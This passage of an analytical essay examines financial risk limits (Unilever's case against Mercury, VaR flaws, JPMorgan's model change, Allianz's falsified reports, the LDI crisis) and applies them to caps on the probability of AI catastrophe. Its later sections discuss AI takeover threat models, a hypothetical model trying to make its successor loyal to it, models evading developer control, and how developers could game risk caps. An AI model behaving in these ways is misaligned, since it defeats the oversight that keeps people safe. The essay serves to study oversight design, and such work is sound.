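That difference is large enough to decide the case. If the manager expects to beat the benchmark by 1 percent, Unilever's standard of one year in twenty allows a tracking error of 2.43 percent, as in the worked mandate, while Mercury's standard of one year in six allows about 4.1 percent. In court documents, Merrill gave the whole fund's peak tracking error as 3.8 percent (Klein, *Risk Oversight Comes Under Fire in Unilever Trial*, 2001). That peak was within Mercury's limit but more than 50 percent above Unilever's.

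Two other choices lowered Mercury's estimate of the chance of a breach. The agreement applied the 3 percent limit to any four successive quarters, but Mercury had calculated the odds for calendar years. Three calendar years contain nine overlapping runs of four quarters, so a manager has nine chances to break the limit instead of three. Tapley compared this to a driver who has budgeted for speeding fines and then finds four times as many cameras on the road. Mercury had also assumed that it would achieve the hoped-for outperformance. Stanyer conceded that assuming no outperformance made the chance of a breach 50 percent higher, which raises it from one year in six to one in four.

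The other limits in the agreement did little to support the 3 percent limit. *Lennard says Unilever contract endorsed him* (Griffiths, 2001) reports Lennard's testimony that the agreement allowed him to hold as few as 12 stocks and that he had never held fewer than 37. A manager can reasonably point to an explicit permission like this when the client complains about concentration. The trustees would have been in a stronger position if they had tightened the cap on single holdings and added a cap on each industry's share.

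Dugald Eadie, who was to be an expert witness for Unilever, interpreted the two figures more simply. At a debate after the trial, described in Euromoney's *A lot of money to get nowhere*, he said they were shorthand for an old request that a manager aim for the top quarter of its peers and stay out of the bottom quarter. Many people in the industry may well have understood them that way, but this reading still leaves the permitted odds unstated. The agreement needed a few more lines setting out a confidence level, a period and an agreed method of calculation.

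### Who was watching

Both sides had warnings well before the dismissal. The British shares had already done badly in 1996, before the new agreement began. That year, Mercury sent Wendy Mayall, the fund's chief investment officer, a detailed report about its problems. She testified that she had not read all of it and that it "went on file somewhere" (Griffiths, 2001, *Unilever fund chief 'ignored warnings'*).

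Mayall's defence was that a client who starts to question investment decisions takes on responsibility for them. In evidence reported by IPE, she called this "extremely dangerous territory" and asked who would then be accountable for what. Stirk similarly testified that trustees were not experts in monitoring performance and that measuring day-to-day risk was not their job (Klein, 2001, *Unilever Trustee Says Managers Should Monitor Risk*). The trustees knew that Mercury held relatively few British shares, but did not realise how risky this was.

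Trustees who leave share picking to a manager can still read the manager's reports. A trustee who set a limit but never asked how the portfolio measured against it would not learn of a breach until the returns came in. According to Herbert Smith's briefing, British trustees had to take all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that their manager was competent and paying attention to diversification, or they could be liable for the manager's failings.

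Mercury was better placed to see the problem, but its controls were weak. John Richards, who led the team responsible for the British shares, testified that he did not monitor the risk of the whole fund. According to Just Food, Mercury's co-head, Carol Galley, accepted that the firm had relied on informal "shoulder-tapping" checks before the fund fell behind, although she considered them adequate. *CIO Admits to Concealing Management Change from Unilever* (Klein, 2001) reports that she also conceded that Mercury had misled the trustees by telling them that senior experts set limits on each manager's decisions.

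Mercury's risk staff reviewed Lennard's positions and concluded that the level of risk was appropriate provided that Mercury had confidence in him, as Klein reported in *Galley* (2001). A risk limit that depends on such confidence is nearly useless, since a firm usually has confidence in the people it puts in charge of large sums. According to Just Food, the judge asked Stanyer whether he was arguing that a better driver has more justification for going at 90 miles an hour than at 70.

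Mercury took until May 1997 to decide that the risk was too high. Just Food reported that when Stanyer was asked what he had learned since January, he attributed the delay to the passage of time, changing opinions and "just a sinking-in". Mercury then took Lennard off the account, but the portfolio kept falling behind.

The limit on realised loss was no help during those months, because the first four quarters under the new agreement did not end until December 1997, when the portfolio was already 7.9 points behind. A lower threshold over a shorter period could have forced a discussion earlier. San Francisco's public pension fund, for example, put managers on a watch list after two quarters of underperformance and then monitored them closely, according to PLANSPONSOR's article on the case. Better still, the trustees could have required a monthly estimate of tracking error. If Tapley's figure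 of 3.5 percent or more is right, tracking error was already well above 2.43 percent when the agreement began.

### Negligence or bad luck

On the trustees' reading of the mandate, the shortfall looks far too large to be chance. That reading implies a manager who expects to finish 1 point ahead each year, with a tracking error of 2.43 percent. The fund instead finished 10.5 points behind over fifteen months. For that period the expected gain is 1.25 points and the standard deviation about 2.7, so the miss was about 4.3 standard deviations. If the same shortfall had occurred in one year, the miss would have been 11.5 points, or about 4.7 standard deviations, with odds of roughly one in 900,000 under a normal distribution. For 1997 alone, the miss was 3.7 standard deviations, with odds of about one in 8,000.

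If the calculation for 1997 uses the 3.8 percent peak that Merrill acknowledged, the shortfall drops to 2.3 standard deviations, or about a one-in-100 event. The shortfall is therefore good evidence that the portfolio carried more risk than a one-in-twenty tolerance allowed, but much weaker evidence against a manager who believed that 3.8 percent was permitted and then had a terrible year.

These odds also assume a normal distribution and independent periods, and Tapley gives reasons to doubt both. Mercury's past results contained more extreme outcomes than a normal distribution would. Its risk model estimated monthly tracking error and multiplied it by the square root of 12, which understates the yearly risk if bad months tend to follow one another. Mercury trailed the benchmark in all eight quarters between April 1996 and March 1998. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, the chance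 of trailing in all eight would be 1 in 256. But when a manager holds much the same bet against banks for two years, the quarterly results are not independent, and the chance of trailing in all eight is much higher.

In 1996 the Basel Committee allowed for a similar problem in its backtest. It accepted that a single sudden change in markets could cause ten exceptions, and that a supervisor might then treat the bank differently from one with ten separate failures. It wanted supervisors to accept this explanation only in the most extraordinary circumstances, because almost any bank in the red zone could offer it.

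Merrill blamed unpredictable markets. It argued that Mercury had checked the portfolio with BARRA, a standard industry risk model, and that building a portfolio was more of an art than a science. According to Clare Harman's report on the trial in Just Food, the BARRA defence became harder to make when Stanyer admitted he had once told colleagues the tool was "to a degree, built on sand". The firm that took over Mercury's mandate also underperformed for two years, and Unilever dropped it, Just Food reported. Professional managers often trail their benchmarks, though that doesn't excuse Mercury.

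The comparison with Lennard's colleagues was more damaging. Eleven of his fourteen British share portfolios carried more active risk in 1996 than any of the 29 run by a separate Mercury team whose job was to take more risk. Luck can't explain that difference, because active risk depends on the bets themselves, not on how they turned out. The comparison also partly avoids the dispute over the missing probability, since Mercury would have had to explain why a mature pension fund with a stated downside tolerance needed more risk than the firm's most aggressive clients.

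Even this might not have been enough. After the settlement, the law firm CMS explained that a client must show that the result fell outside the range a competent manager could have produced, and that careless management caused it. Missing a target or doing worse than other managers does not prove either point. Eadie had worked for Unilever's side for eighteen months, but he did not think Mercury was guilty of fraud or incompetence. He thought it had failed to keep up with changes in investment management.

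### What the trustees got for their number

The two sides settled in December 2001, after 28 days in court. Merrill paid an undisclosed sum without admitting liability. Press reports put the sum at around £70 million, a little over half the claim. Before the trial, according to PLANSPONSOR, the fund had insisted on about £75 million and Merrill had offered £20 million. Eadie guessed that the whole affair had cost £10 million. The judge doubted whether the trial had been necessary, since the parties had known most of the issues when they tried mediation.

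The trustees could have dismissed Mercury without the 3 percent tolerance, since other pension funds routinely dropped managers for poor performance without any such clause. The tolerance made it easier to argue that Mercury had known how much risk its client would accept, and so to claim compensation for a disappointing result. Herbert Smith thought trustees could bring a negligence claim without a stated tolerance, but described a stated tolerance as a clear indicator of what they would accept.

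Compensation arrived nearly four years after the dismissal. A pension fund could tolerate that delay because it had lost money, which Merrill could repay. Mercury had not reduced the risk in time despite the 3 percent figure, and the payment left open what a manager must do when given such a figure. CMS knew of no reported decision in which a court had found a fund manager negligent. Only one other pension fund, that of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, reportedly recovered money from Mercury, also by settling out of court, although many people had expected a wave of claims.

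The trial stopped on the day Eadie was due to start giving evidence, so no court has ruled on whether Mercury should have worked to one year in twenty or one year in six.

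## How financial risk limits have been gamed or have failed

Mercury's breach was easy to see because its returns fell far below the agreed level, and the two sides could argue about why. A client is worse off when the reported figure stays under the limit while the risk grows, whether the manager arranged this or is as surprised as the client. Investors have lost billions both ways, and most of these disasters led someone to propose a fix.

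### Losses placed beyond the line

VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold, so a large loss does not affect the figure if it is rare enough. A position that loses $100 with a probability of 0.9 percent and otherwise loses nothing has a 99 percent VaR of zero, because the chance of no loss is 99.1 percent. (A real position would also earn a small premium, which is the reason to hold it.) The VaR would still be zero if the position were ten times as large, so a VaR limit does not restrict its size.

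Adding a second, independent position of the same kind raises the chance of at least one loss to 1 − 0.991², or 1.8 percent. Because this is more than 1 percent, the VaR jumps to $100. Expected shortfall works better. For a single position, nine-tenths of the worst 1 percent of outcomes are a loss of $100 and the rest are no loss, so the average loss is $90.

| | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
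|---|---|---|---|
| One position that can lose $100 | 0.9% | $0 | $90 |
| One position that can lose $1,000 | 0.9% | $0 | $900 |
| Two independent positions that can lose $100 each | 1.8% | $100 | $101 |

(The formula for expected shortfall given earlier suits losses that vary smoothly. For all-or-nothing losses like these, the measure has to be an average over exactly the worst 1 percent of outcomes.)

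*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sound risk measure should have. A portfolio that always does worse than another should never get a lower figure. Doubling every position should double the figure, and adding a sum of cash should reduce it by that sum. The figure for two portfolios combined should be no larger than the sum of their separate figures. VaR fails this last condition, called subadditivity. For example, two trading desks could each truthfully report a VaR of zero to a firm whose own VaR was $100. An AI limit written as a VaR would have the same flaw, since a developer with a 0.9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month would have a monthly 99 percent VaR of zero.

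An honest manager can also end up in this position. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro show that a rational investor under a VaR limit often holds more in risky assets than one with no limit, and loses more when losses come. The limit only requires losses to stay small in, say, 99 outcomes out of 100. The very worst outcomes cost the most to insure against, so the investor covers the moderately bad ones and leaves the worst uncovered. This theoretical result assumes that investors can trade continuously and insure against any outcome. It shows that managers have a motive to take this risk, but gives little evidence of how many real managers act on it.

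LJM Partners, an American investment firm, used a strategy of this kind, betting that markets would stay calm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the strategy's risks as "remote but extreme". In its complaint, the SEC (2021) alleged that LJM told investors that the worst daily loss it expected in its mutual fund was 20 percent. The firm got this figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9 percent, and rounding up. Every trading day, LJM's software also ran a stress test, which calculated what the portfolio would lose in a repeat of past crises, but the firm did not base its estimate on these results. When volatility jumped in February 2018, LJM's funds lost more than 80 percent of their value.

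Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. The Basel Committee has since made a similar change, replacing 99 percent VaR with 97.5 percent expected shortfall in its rules on how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. The two figures are almost identical when returns are normally distributed, so the change mainly affects banks whose extreme losses are larger than that distribution implies.

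Expected shortfall captures a rare loss only if the model includes it. Suppose the $100 loss has a 0.9 percent chance of occurring each year. There is a 91 percent chance that ten years of records will contain no such loss, and a model built only on those records would give an expected shortfall of zero too. Expected shortfall is also harder to check against actual losses, and supervisors still backtest banks mainly by counting VaR exceptions.

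### A strategy the limits did not capture

AIMCo, which invests for Alberta's public pension plans, lost C$2.1 billion on a similar bet in March 2020. VOLTS, short for Volatility Trading Strategy, was one of 52 strategies that the firm's share-trading group used to try to beat the market. The firm's risk system was not built for what VOLTS had become. The board's own account, AIMCo's *VOLTS Investment Strategy Review* (2020), contains no accusation that anyone hid the risk.

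The strategy began in 2013, mostly with small variance swaps. A variance swap is a bet on how much a share index will move. The seller collects a fixed amount and pays out in proportion to the square of the index's actual volatility, so the payout quadruples when volatility doubles. In January 2018 AIMCo started moving into capped-uncapped swaps and made the whole strategy much larger at the same time. In these, the fund sells a swap with no limit on the payout and buys one whose payout is capped. The two cancel out until volatility passes the cap. The fund earns a fee for bearing the whole loss beyond that point.

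The figures below are for an invented contract that pays $1 per point of variance, with the fixed amount set at a volatility of 20 percent and the cap at 50 percent.

| Actual volatility | Seller of an ordinary variance swap | Fund in a capped-uncapped trade |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Gains $175 | Keeps the fee |
| 20% | Breaks even | Keeps the fee |
| 45% | Loses $1,625 | Keeps the fee |
| 80% | Loses $6,000 | Loses $3,900, less the fee |
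| 100% | Loses $9,600 | Loses $7,500, less the fee |

AIMCo's system measured VaR over a year at 95 percent confidence. If volatility stays below the cap in at least 95 percent of outcomes, such a measure shows no losses from the capped-uncapped trade. The board concluded that the system would have reported minimal risk. Staff already knew that the system had limitations and were replacing it.

Simpler limits would not have helped much either. A trustee can easily check the ranges that Alberta's public service plan sets for its asset mix, but a swap ties up almost no money until it starts losing value, so it hardly shows in the mix.

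AIMCo's risk staff did find the problem. By January 2020 they had modelled the new swaps and asked for more attention to the risk of a very unlikely but extreme loss. The traders began to reduce the position in early March, when they could no longer get out without heavy losses. The board blamed the investment and risk staff for not challenging the trades strongly enough, and said that the analysis reached senior management and the board too late and incomplete. AIMCo lost about 2 percent of its portfolio, which was painful for its clients but easily survivable.

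The board adopted ten changes. Risk staff must now review every new strategy independently, with stress tests, and say whether the standard risk measure is good enough for it and whether the firm could sell the positions reasonably quickly. Anyone who changes a strategy's design must get it approved again as if it were new, a rule that would have applied to VOLTS in January 2018. Managers must also report risks that could cause outsized losses even when the strategy is within its limit.

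The board was confident that the later version of VOLTS would not pass this process. But it warned that a determined person can usually find a way around rules, and it considered a change of culture more important than any of the new procedures. The board may well be right, but trustees can check whether a stress test took place much more easily than they can assess a culture. Alberta's finance minister dismissed the entire board in late 2024, and McGill University's *Instability at Alberta's public pension fund could undermine its effectiveness* (2024) notes that the 2020 losses had damaged public confidence in the firm.

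Stress tests are the standard remedy for strategies whose risks VaR misses, but if an overseer tests only some of the parties, the risk may move to the others. According to Institutional Investor's *Amateurish Trades Blew Up AIMCo's Volatility Program, Experts Say*, the banks on the other side of AIMCo's trades were paying to move crash risk off their books so that they could pass their own stress tests. The tests made the banks safer, but the risk went to a pension manager whose system could not measure it. Regulators presumably did not intend to shift that risk to Alberta's pensioners.

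### A new model that halved the risk

A manager who is over a risk limit can sell positions, ask for a higher limit or change the way the risk is calculated. JPMorgan Chase changed the calculation in 2012. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion that year on a portfolio of credit derivatives. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), named after a trader known in the market as the London Whale.

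In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised that limit. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, though the positions were no safer than before. With room under the limit again, the traders kept adding to the positions, and the portfolio's net size roughly tripled in the first quarter, to $157 billion.

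The new model was also badly built. The bank's own investigation found that staff ran it by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have used their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

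JPMorgan had other limits besides VaR, and the office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. According to the subcommittee, managers mostly disregarded the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Limits only record a desk's risk-taking if the desk can breach them several times a day and nobody makes it sell anything.

Backtesting would eventually have exposed a halved VaR. If returns are normal and a bank reports half its true 99 percent VaR, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12 percent of days, or 30 times a year. A smaller understatement is much safer for the bank. If it understates its VaR by a tenth, it can expect about 4.5 such exceptions a year and has a slightly better than even chance of staying in the green zone, where it faces no penalty.

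### Whether banks do this regularly

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked for the practice beyond a single bank's scandal, in the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Its 497 quarterly observations each record one bank's reported VaR and the number of days on which the bank's losses exceeded that figure.

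Their method depends on the fact that if a bank reports its VaR honestly, its losses should exceed that figure on one day in a hundred, however much risk it takes. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so the number of exceptions should stay the same. Nor should that number depend on how much capital the bank has. But a bank that is short of capital has a stronger reason to understate its risk, and if it gets caught, the penalty comes later, when raising money may be easier.

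The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the roughly 0.63 that honest reporting would have produced, but the rate varied widely by period. It was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The banks' risk estimates were too cautious in quiet years and far too low during the crisis, when regulators most needed accurate ones.

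Market turmoil could explain that pattern without any misreporting. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and adjusted for whatever affected all the banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase more than twice as large as the sample's average number of exceptions. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a bank's shares did badly, and when the financial system was under stress.

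Begley and colleagues tested whether the crisis could explain this pattern by hitting some banks harder, draining their capital and breaking their models at the same time. They looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a lot to lose from a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the yellow-zone penalty and has less to lose from another. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Broken models don't obviously explain that jump, because they should get worse gradually as exceptions accumulate rather than suddenly at five.

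Reported VaR should rise after a volatile period, but this link was weaker at banks with less capital. This suggests that these banks were using their freedom to choose the volatility figures in their models to keep reported VaR down.

This is good but indirect evidence of a systematic bias. Nobody observed the behavior directly, the sample included only 16 banks, and most of the exceptions came from one crisis. A bank just over the boundary may also differ from one just under it in ways the data don't show. Still, the incentive, the timing and the boundary all support the same conclusion. The banks did this while supervisors were counting their exceptions and charging for them, so the backtest had not removed the incentive.

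The usual remedy is to require approval before a manager changes a model. JPMorgan already required approval, but its internal review group approved the new model despite its flaws. The bank's main federal regulator was notified of the January breaches and the coming model change but did not follow up on them. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that sharply lowers reported risk.

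Norway requires its sovereign fund to keep producing figures under the old method for two years after a change. This rule seems stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the new model. If JPMorgan had published figures from both models, investors would have seen that the office was still far over its limit. The rule wouldn't catch a bank that uses a model that understates risk from the start and never changes it.

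### Reports that were false

Allianz Global Investors' American arm sold its Structured Alpha funds to about 114 institutional investors, including pension funds. The funds traded options, and the managers promised to hold hedges that would protect investors in a sudden crash. From late 2015, as those hedges became more expensive, the managers secretly bought cheaper ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged*.

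A cheap hedge looks much like an expensive one until the market falls. If a share index is at 100, for example, one option might pay out when the index drops below 85, and a cheaper one only when it drops below 65. If the index falls to 66, the first pays 19 and the second pays nothing. In every month without a crash, the fund with the cheaper hedge looks better because it has spent less.

The managers then altered the reports. The SEC (2022) describes one risk report in which they changed the loss in a simulated market crash from 42.15 to 4.15 percent by deleting the digit 2. They also cut one day's loss from 18.26 to 9.26 percent. Both altered figures kept all thirteen of the original decimal places, so anyone with the original figures could have spotted the changes immediately, but the investors did not have them.

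Lead manager Gregoire Tournant had told investors that Allianz was a "master cop" who would make sure that he followed the risk guidelines. But nobody in risk or compliance at the American firm checked whether the hedges were within the promised range, or had the job of checking. The funds brought in about a quarter of the firm's revenue, which probably discouraged scrutiny. The firm's largest client had obtained a special risk programme with specific parameters, but the managers did not apply it consistently, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022). The client had negotiated the limit, as a careful trustee is supposed to do, but had no way to see the positions.

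When markets crashed in March 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion in market value, including over $3.2 billion of the money investors had put in. Some funds lost more than 90 percent. The American firm pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and it and its parent paid over $5 billion to the victims. The firm also lost the right to advise American registered funds for ten years. Tournant pleaded guilty in 2024 to two counts of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months of home confinement (Cyprus Mail, *Former Allianz employee spared prison time over $7 billion funds collapse*, 2024). Compared with Unilever's trustees, the investors recovered a lot fairly quickly, but they had the help of a criminal case and a rich parent company.

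The remedy for false reports is to have someone else check the holdings and their value, but this check can fail if the documents it relies on are false. In another fraud, at the investment firm Infinity Q, the founder forged trade confirmations to deceive the funds' independent auditor, according to the SEC. An auditor can avoid this by getting the confirmations directly from the banks on the other side of the trades.

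Clients can also demand evidence that a manager's controls are in use, not just a description of them, as a consultant advises in Chief Investment Officer's *Structured Alpha Manager Settlement Offers Due Diligence Lessons*. For Structured Alpha, a list of the options held on a few dates chosen by the client would probably have been enough, if it came from someone other than the managers and the client had someone who could read it. Any AI limit that relies on a developer's own records will raise the same question of who supplies the evidence.

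### Limits that make everyone sell at once

British pension funds got into trouble in September 2022 although nobody had falsified anything. The pensions they have promised cost more, in today's money, when interest rates fall. To offset this, many trustees used liability-driven investment (LDI), holding assets, mainly British government bonds (gilts), whose value rises and falls with the cost of the pensions. Many LDI funds borrowed to buy more gilts, which left trustees with money to invest in shares and other assets.

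The lenders wanted security, so an LDI fund had to keep its borrowing within a limit relative to its own money. Suppose a fund had £100 million of its own and £200 million of borrowing, all invested in long-dated gilts that lose about 20 percent of their value when yields rise by one percentage point. After a rise of that size, its £300 million of gilts would be worth £240 million. It would still owe £200 million, leaving £40 million of its own, so its gilts would be worth six times its own money instead of three. To get back to three without new cash, it would have to sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it had left.

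One fund can do that without much effect on prices. In 2022 many funds held the same gilts under similar limits. After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, the yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in a few days. The funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down and yields up and forced more sales. On 28 September the Bank of England intervened, and by mid-October it had bought £19.3 billion of gilts.

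Each limit made sense for the lender and the fund that had agreed to it. In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with VaR limits similarly made share prices more volatile in falling markets. The pension schemes were short of cash that week but were not getting poorer overall, because higher yields cut the cost of their promised pensions, often by more than they lost on gilts. Schemes that shared a pooled LDI fund had particular difficulty, because the fund's manager needed money within days from boards of trustees that might meet four times a year.

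The remedy was a larger buffer. In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, with a further margin for day-to-day movements, and The Pensions Regulator issued matching guidance the next month. If a fund holds ℓ times its own money in gilts, and those gilts lose a fraction D of their value for each point that yields rise, then the rise that wipes it out is roughly

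y = 1 / (ℓD)

With D at 0.2, a rise of about 1.7 points would wipe out the fund in the example. To survive a rise of 2.5 points, it could hold at most twice its own money in gilts. To keep this larger buffer, trustees must either hedge less of their interest-rate risk or keep less in investments that might earn more.

It seems to have worked so far. In 2025, yields on 30-year gilts rose above their 2022 peak without setting off another round of forced selling. But that rise took many months, which gave trustees time to move cash, so it was an easier test than 2022. A fund that uses up its buffer still has to sell into a falling market. Norway's sovereign fund can let its board decide whether to sell after a breach because, unlike a pension fund that has borrowed against its gilts, it has little debt and no lender demanding cash.

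## Limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe

Trustees can tell a manager to keep the chance of losing more than $15 million below 5 percent a year, which sets both a loss threshold and a maximum probability of exceeding it. An overseer could set the same kind of limit for an AI developer, measured in deaths instead of dollars. This would limit the harm more directly than any other limit on AI. However, compliance would be very hard to check, because the limit concerns an event that the overseer hopes will never happen.

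### Severity and probability

Koessler and colleagues set out an early version of the idea in 2024. They define a risk threshold as a limit on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, a regulator might say that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The threshold needs both parts because a 1 percent ceiling is meaningless without a specified harm, and a ban on killing a thousand people doesn't set how small the chance of doing so must be.

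Regulators in other industries often set several such pairs, and the probabilities they permit vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Britain's rules for transporting dangerous substances were at the lenient end, and Switzerland's rules for fixed installations and tunnels were at the strict end. An AI regulator looking to other industries could therefore find precedents for very different limits.

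The figure also depends on which dangers and what period it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. A limit that covers only harm within 12 months might miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

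The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, fixes a severity and leaves out the probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

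- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

People sometimes shorten the first figure to 50 deaths, but serious injuries count as well.

"Foreseeable and material" presumably rules out far-fetched risks, but a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten-thousand chance might both qualify. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. The law sets no maximum probability, however, so a framework could allow a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe without exceeding a legal limit. Trustees who wrote a mandate this way would define a bad year as a loss of $15 million and ask the manager to describe how it planned to avoid one.

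### One percent a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the government require a set of outside assessors, each with the access of an employee, to estimate how much existential risk a company's operations would create over a coming period. The company's official probability would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights used for every company.

The cap of 1 percent a month comes from an example. Suppose that AI companies working at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Suppose also that this would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project assumes that its regime could reduce the chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months.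 If each carries the same independent risk h, the chance of at least one takeover is

1 − (1 − h)⁵⁴

At 1 percent per company per month, the total risk is 42 percent, close to the target. A total risk of 75 percent at full speed implies about 2.5 percent per company per month, so the cap would cut the monthly risk by about 60 percent.

The process would take 18 months at full speed, but the proposal is meant to slow it down. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States acting alone could delay it by at most about a year. If the process took 30 months and each of the three companies ran a 1 percent risk every month, the total risk would be 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each company's average risk would have to fall to about 0.57 percent a month.

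An overseer could avoid this problem by giving each company a risk budget for the whole period. To keep the combined risk from three companies below 40 percent, it could allow each about 16 percent. A company that took longer would have to run less risk each month, whereas under a monthly cap it gets a new allowance every month until it stops.

The AI Futures Project offers 1 percent only as an illustrative average. It would set the monthly maximum higher, because the early months might be safer than the later ones. It also admits that the figure is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash. The project defends the figure by arguing that developing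 AI at full speed would be more dangerous, and that even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

The cap's effect depends on what the assessors already believe about the risk. An assessor who thought 18 months at full speed carried a total risk of 5 percent, instead of 75 percent, would report less than 0.1 percent per company per month. Every company would then be far below the cap without changing anything.

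Still, a cap on risk rewards companies for making safer choices, which cruder limits such as a cap on computing power do not. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the company can lower its risk figure by withdrawing the model. It can also lower the figure by using a design that is slower but easier to supervise.

The proposal lists many drawbacks. The scheme needs competent assessors who produce accurate numbers, but an existing assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical risk estimates. Companies would press the assessors to report less risk. A government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. Companies would also have more reason to reduce this month's risk than to pay for research that might take years. The AI Futures Project worries that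 a badly run version could displace limits that are harder to game.

The assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. A takeover would probably happen in steps. An early step might be a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one might be the deaths of a billion people. The AI Futures Project prefers to use an early step as the marker, because governments might lose the power to intervene well before a late one, but early markers are vaguer and harder to agree on.

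Even the method of averaging could decide whether a company complies. Suppose three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. Their simple average is 1.2 percent, which exceeds the cap, but their median is 0.5 percent, which does not. If the highest estimate had a weight of one tenth and the other two shared the rest equally, the average would be 0.6 percent, also under the cap. JPMorgan got back under its limit in 2012 by changing its risk model, and changing the weights would bring an AI company under its cap in the same way. The overseer should fix the weights before seeing any estimates. After any change of method, it should keep publishing the figure under the old one, as Norway does for its sovereign fund.

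### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the cap is in force and nothing terrible happens. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monthly risk is below 1 percent, an overseer needs a clean record so long that it would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if the risk were 1 percent. The number of company-months required is

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

or 299. Three companies would need more than eight years to accumulate that many. A bank supervisor gets 299 daily observations in a little over 14 months, and some of those will be losses, which are informative too.

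After 54 clean company-months, the 95 percent upper bound on the monthly risk is still 5.4 percent. That is more than five times the cap and about twice the risk that the AI Futures Project's example implies for companies with no limit.

| True risk per company-month | Chance of a clean record over 54 company-months | Chance of a clean record over 299 company-months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |
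| 1% | 58% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A clean record over the 18 months would be only about 2.3 times as likely if all three companies had kept to the 1 percent cap as if they had all ignored it and run at 2.5 percent. Such a record would therefore be weak evidence for trusting the companies with the next 18 months.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays constant and that the companies' risks are independent. Companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so last year's record may be a poor guide to next year's model. If all three companies train their models in similar ways, their months without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent months would be.

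A single failure could also end the record, because an AI takeover might leave no overseer to report it. Any overseer who can still check the record will therefore find no such failure in it, whatever the risk has been.

Aviation has a similar difficulty with sample size. An aircraft type would have to fly for about 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate, from flights alone and at the same confidence, a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. A limit can still be useful when a disaster is too rare to observe often enough, if there is another way to estimate the risk.

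### Building an estimate from parts

The nuclear industry estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Many small failures happen often enough for engineers to count them, even if the whole accident has never happened.

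Koessler and colleagues describe a similar approach to biological weapons. One assessor would estimate how much an AI model adds to the risk at the stage of having the idea, and others would do the same for acquiring, multiplying, formulating and releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the total towards a figure the company wants. If an attack needs all five stages, and each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, then

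P(attack succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If an attack has five stages, each with a 40 percent chance of success, its overall chance is about 1 percent. Small errors in the same direction multiply, so if each assessor estimates 30 percent instead of 40, the combined estimate is 0.24 percent, about a quarter of the correct figure.

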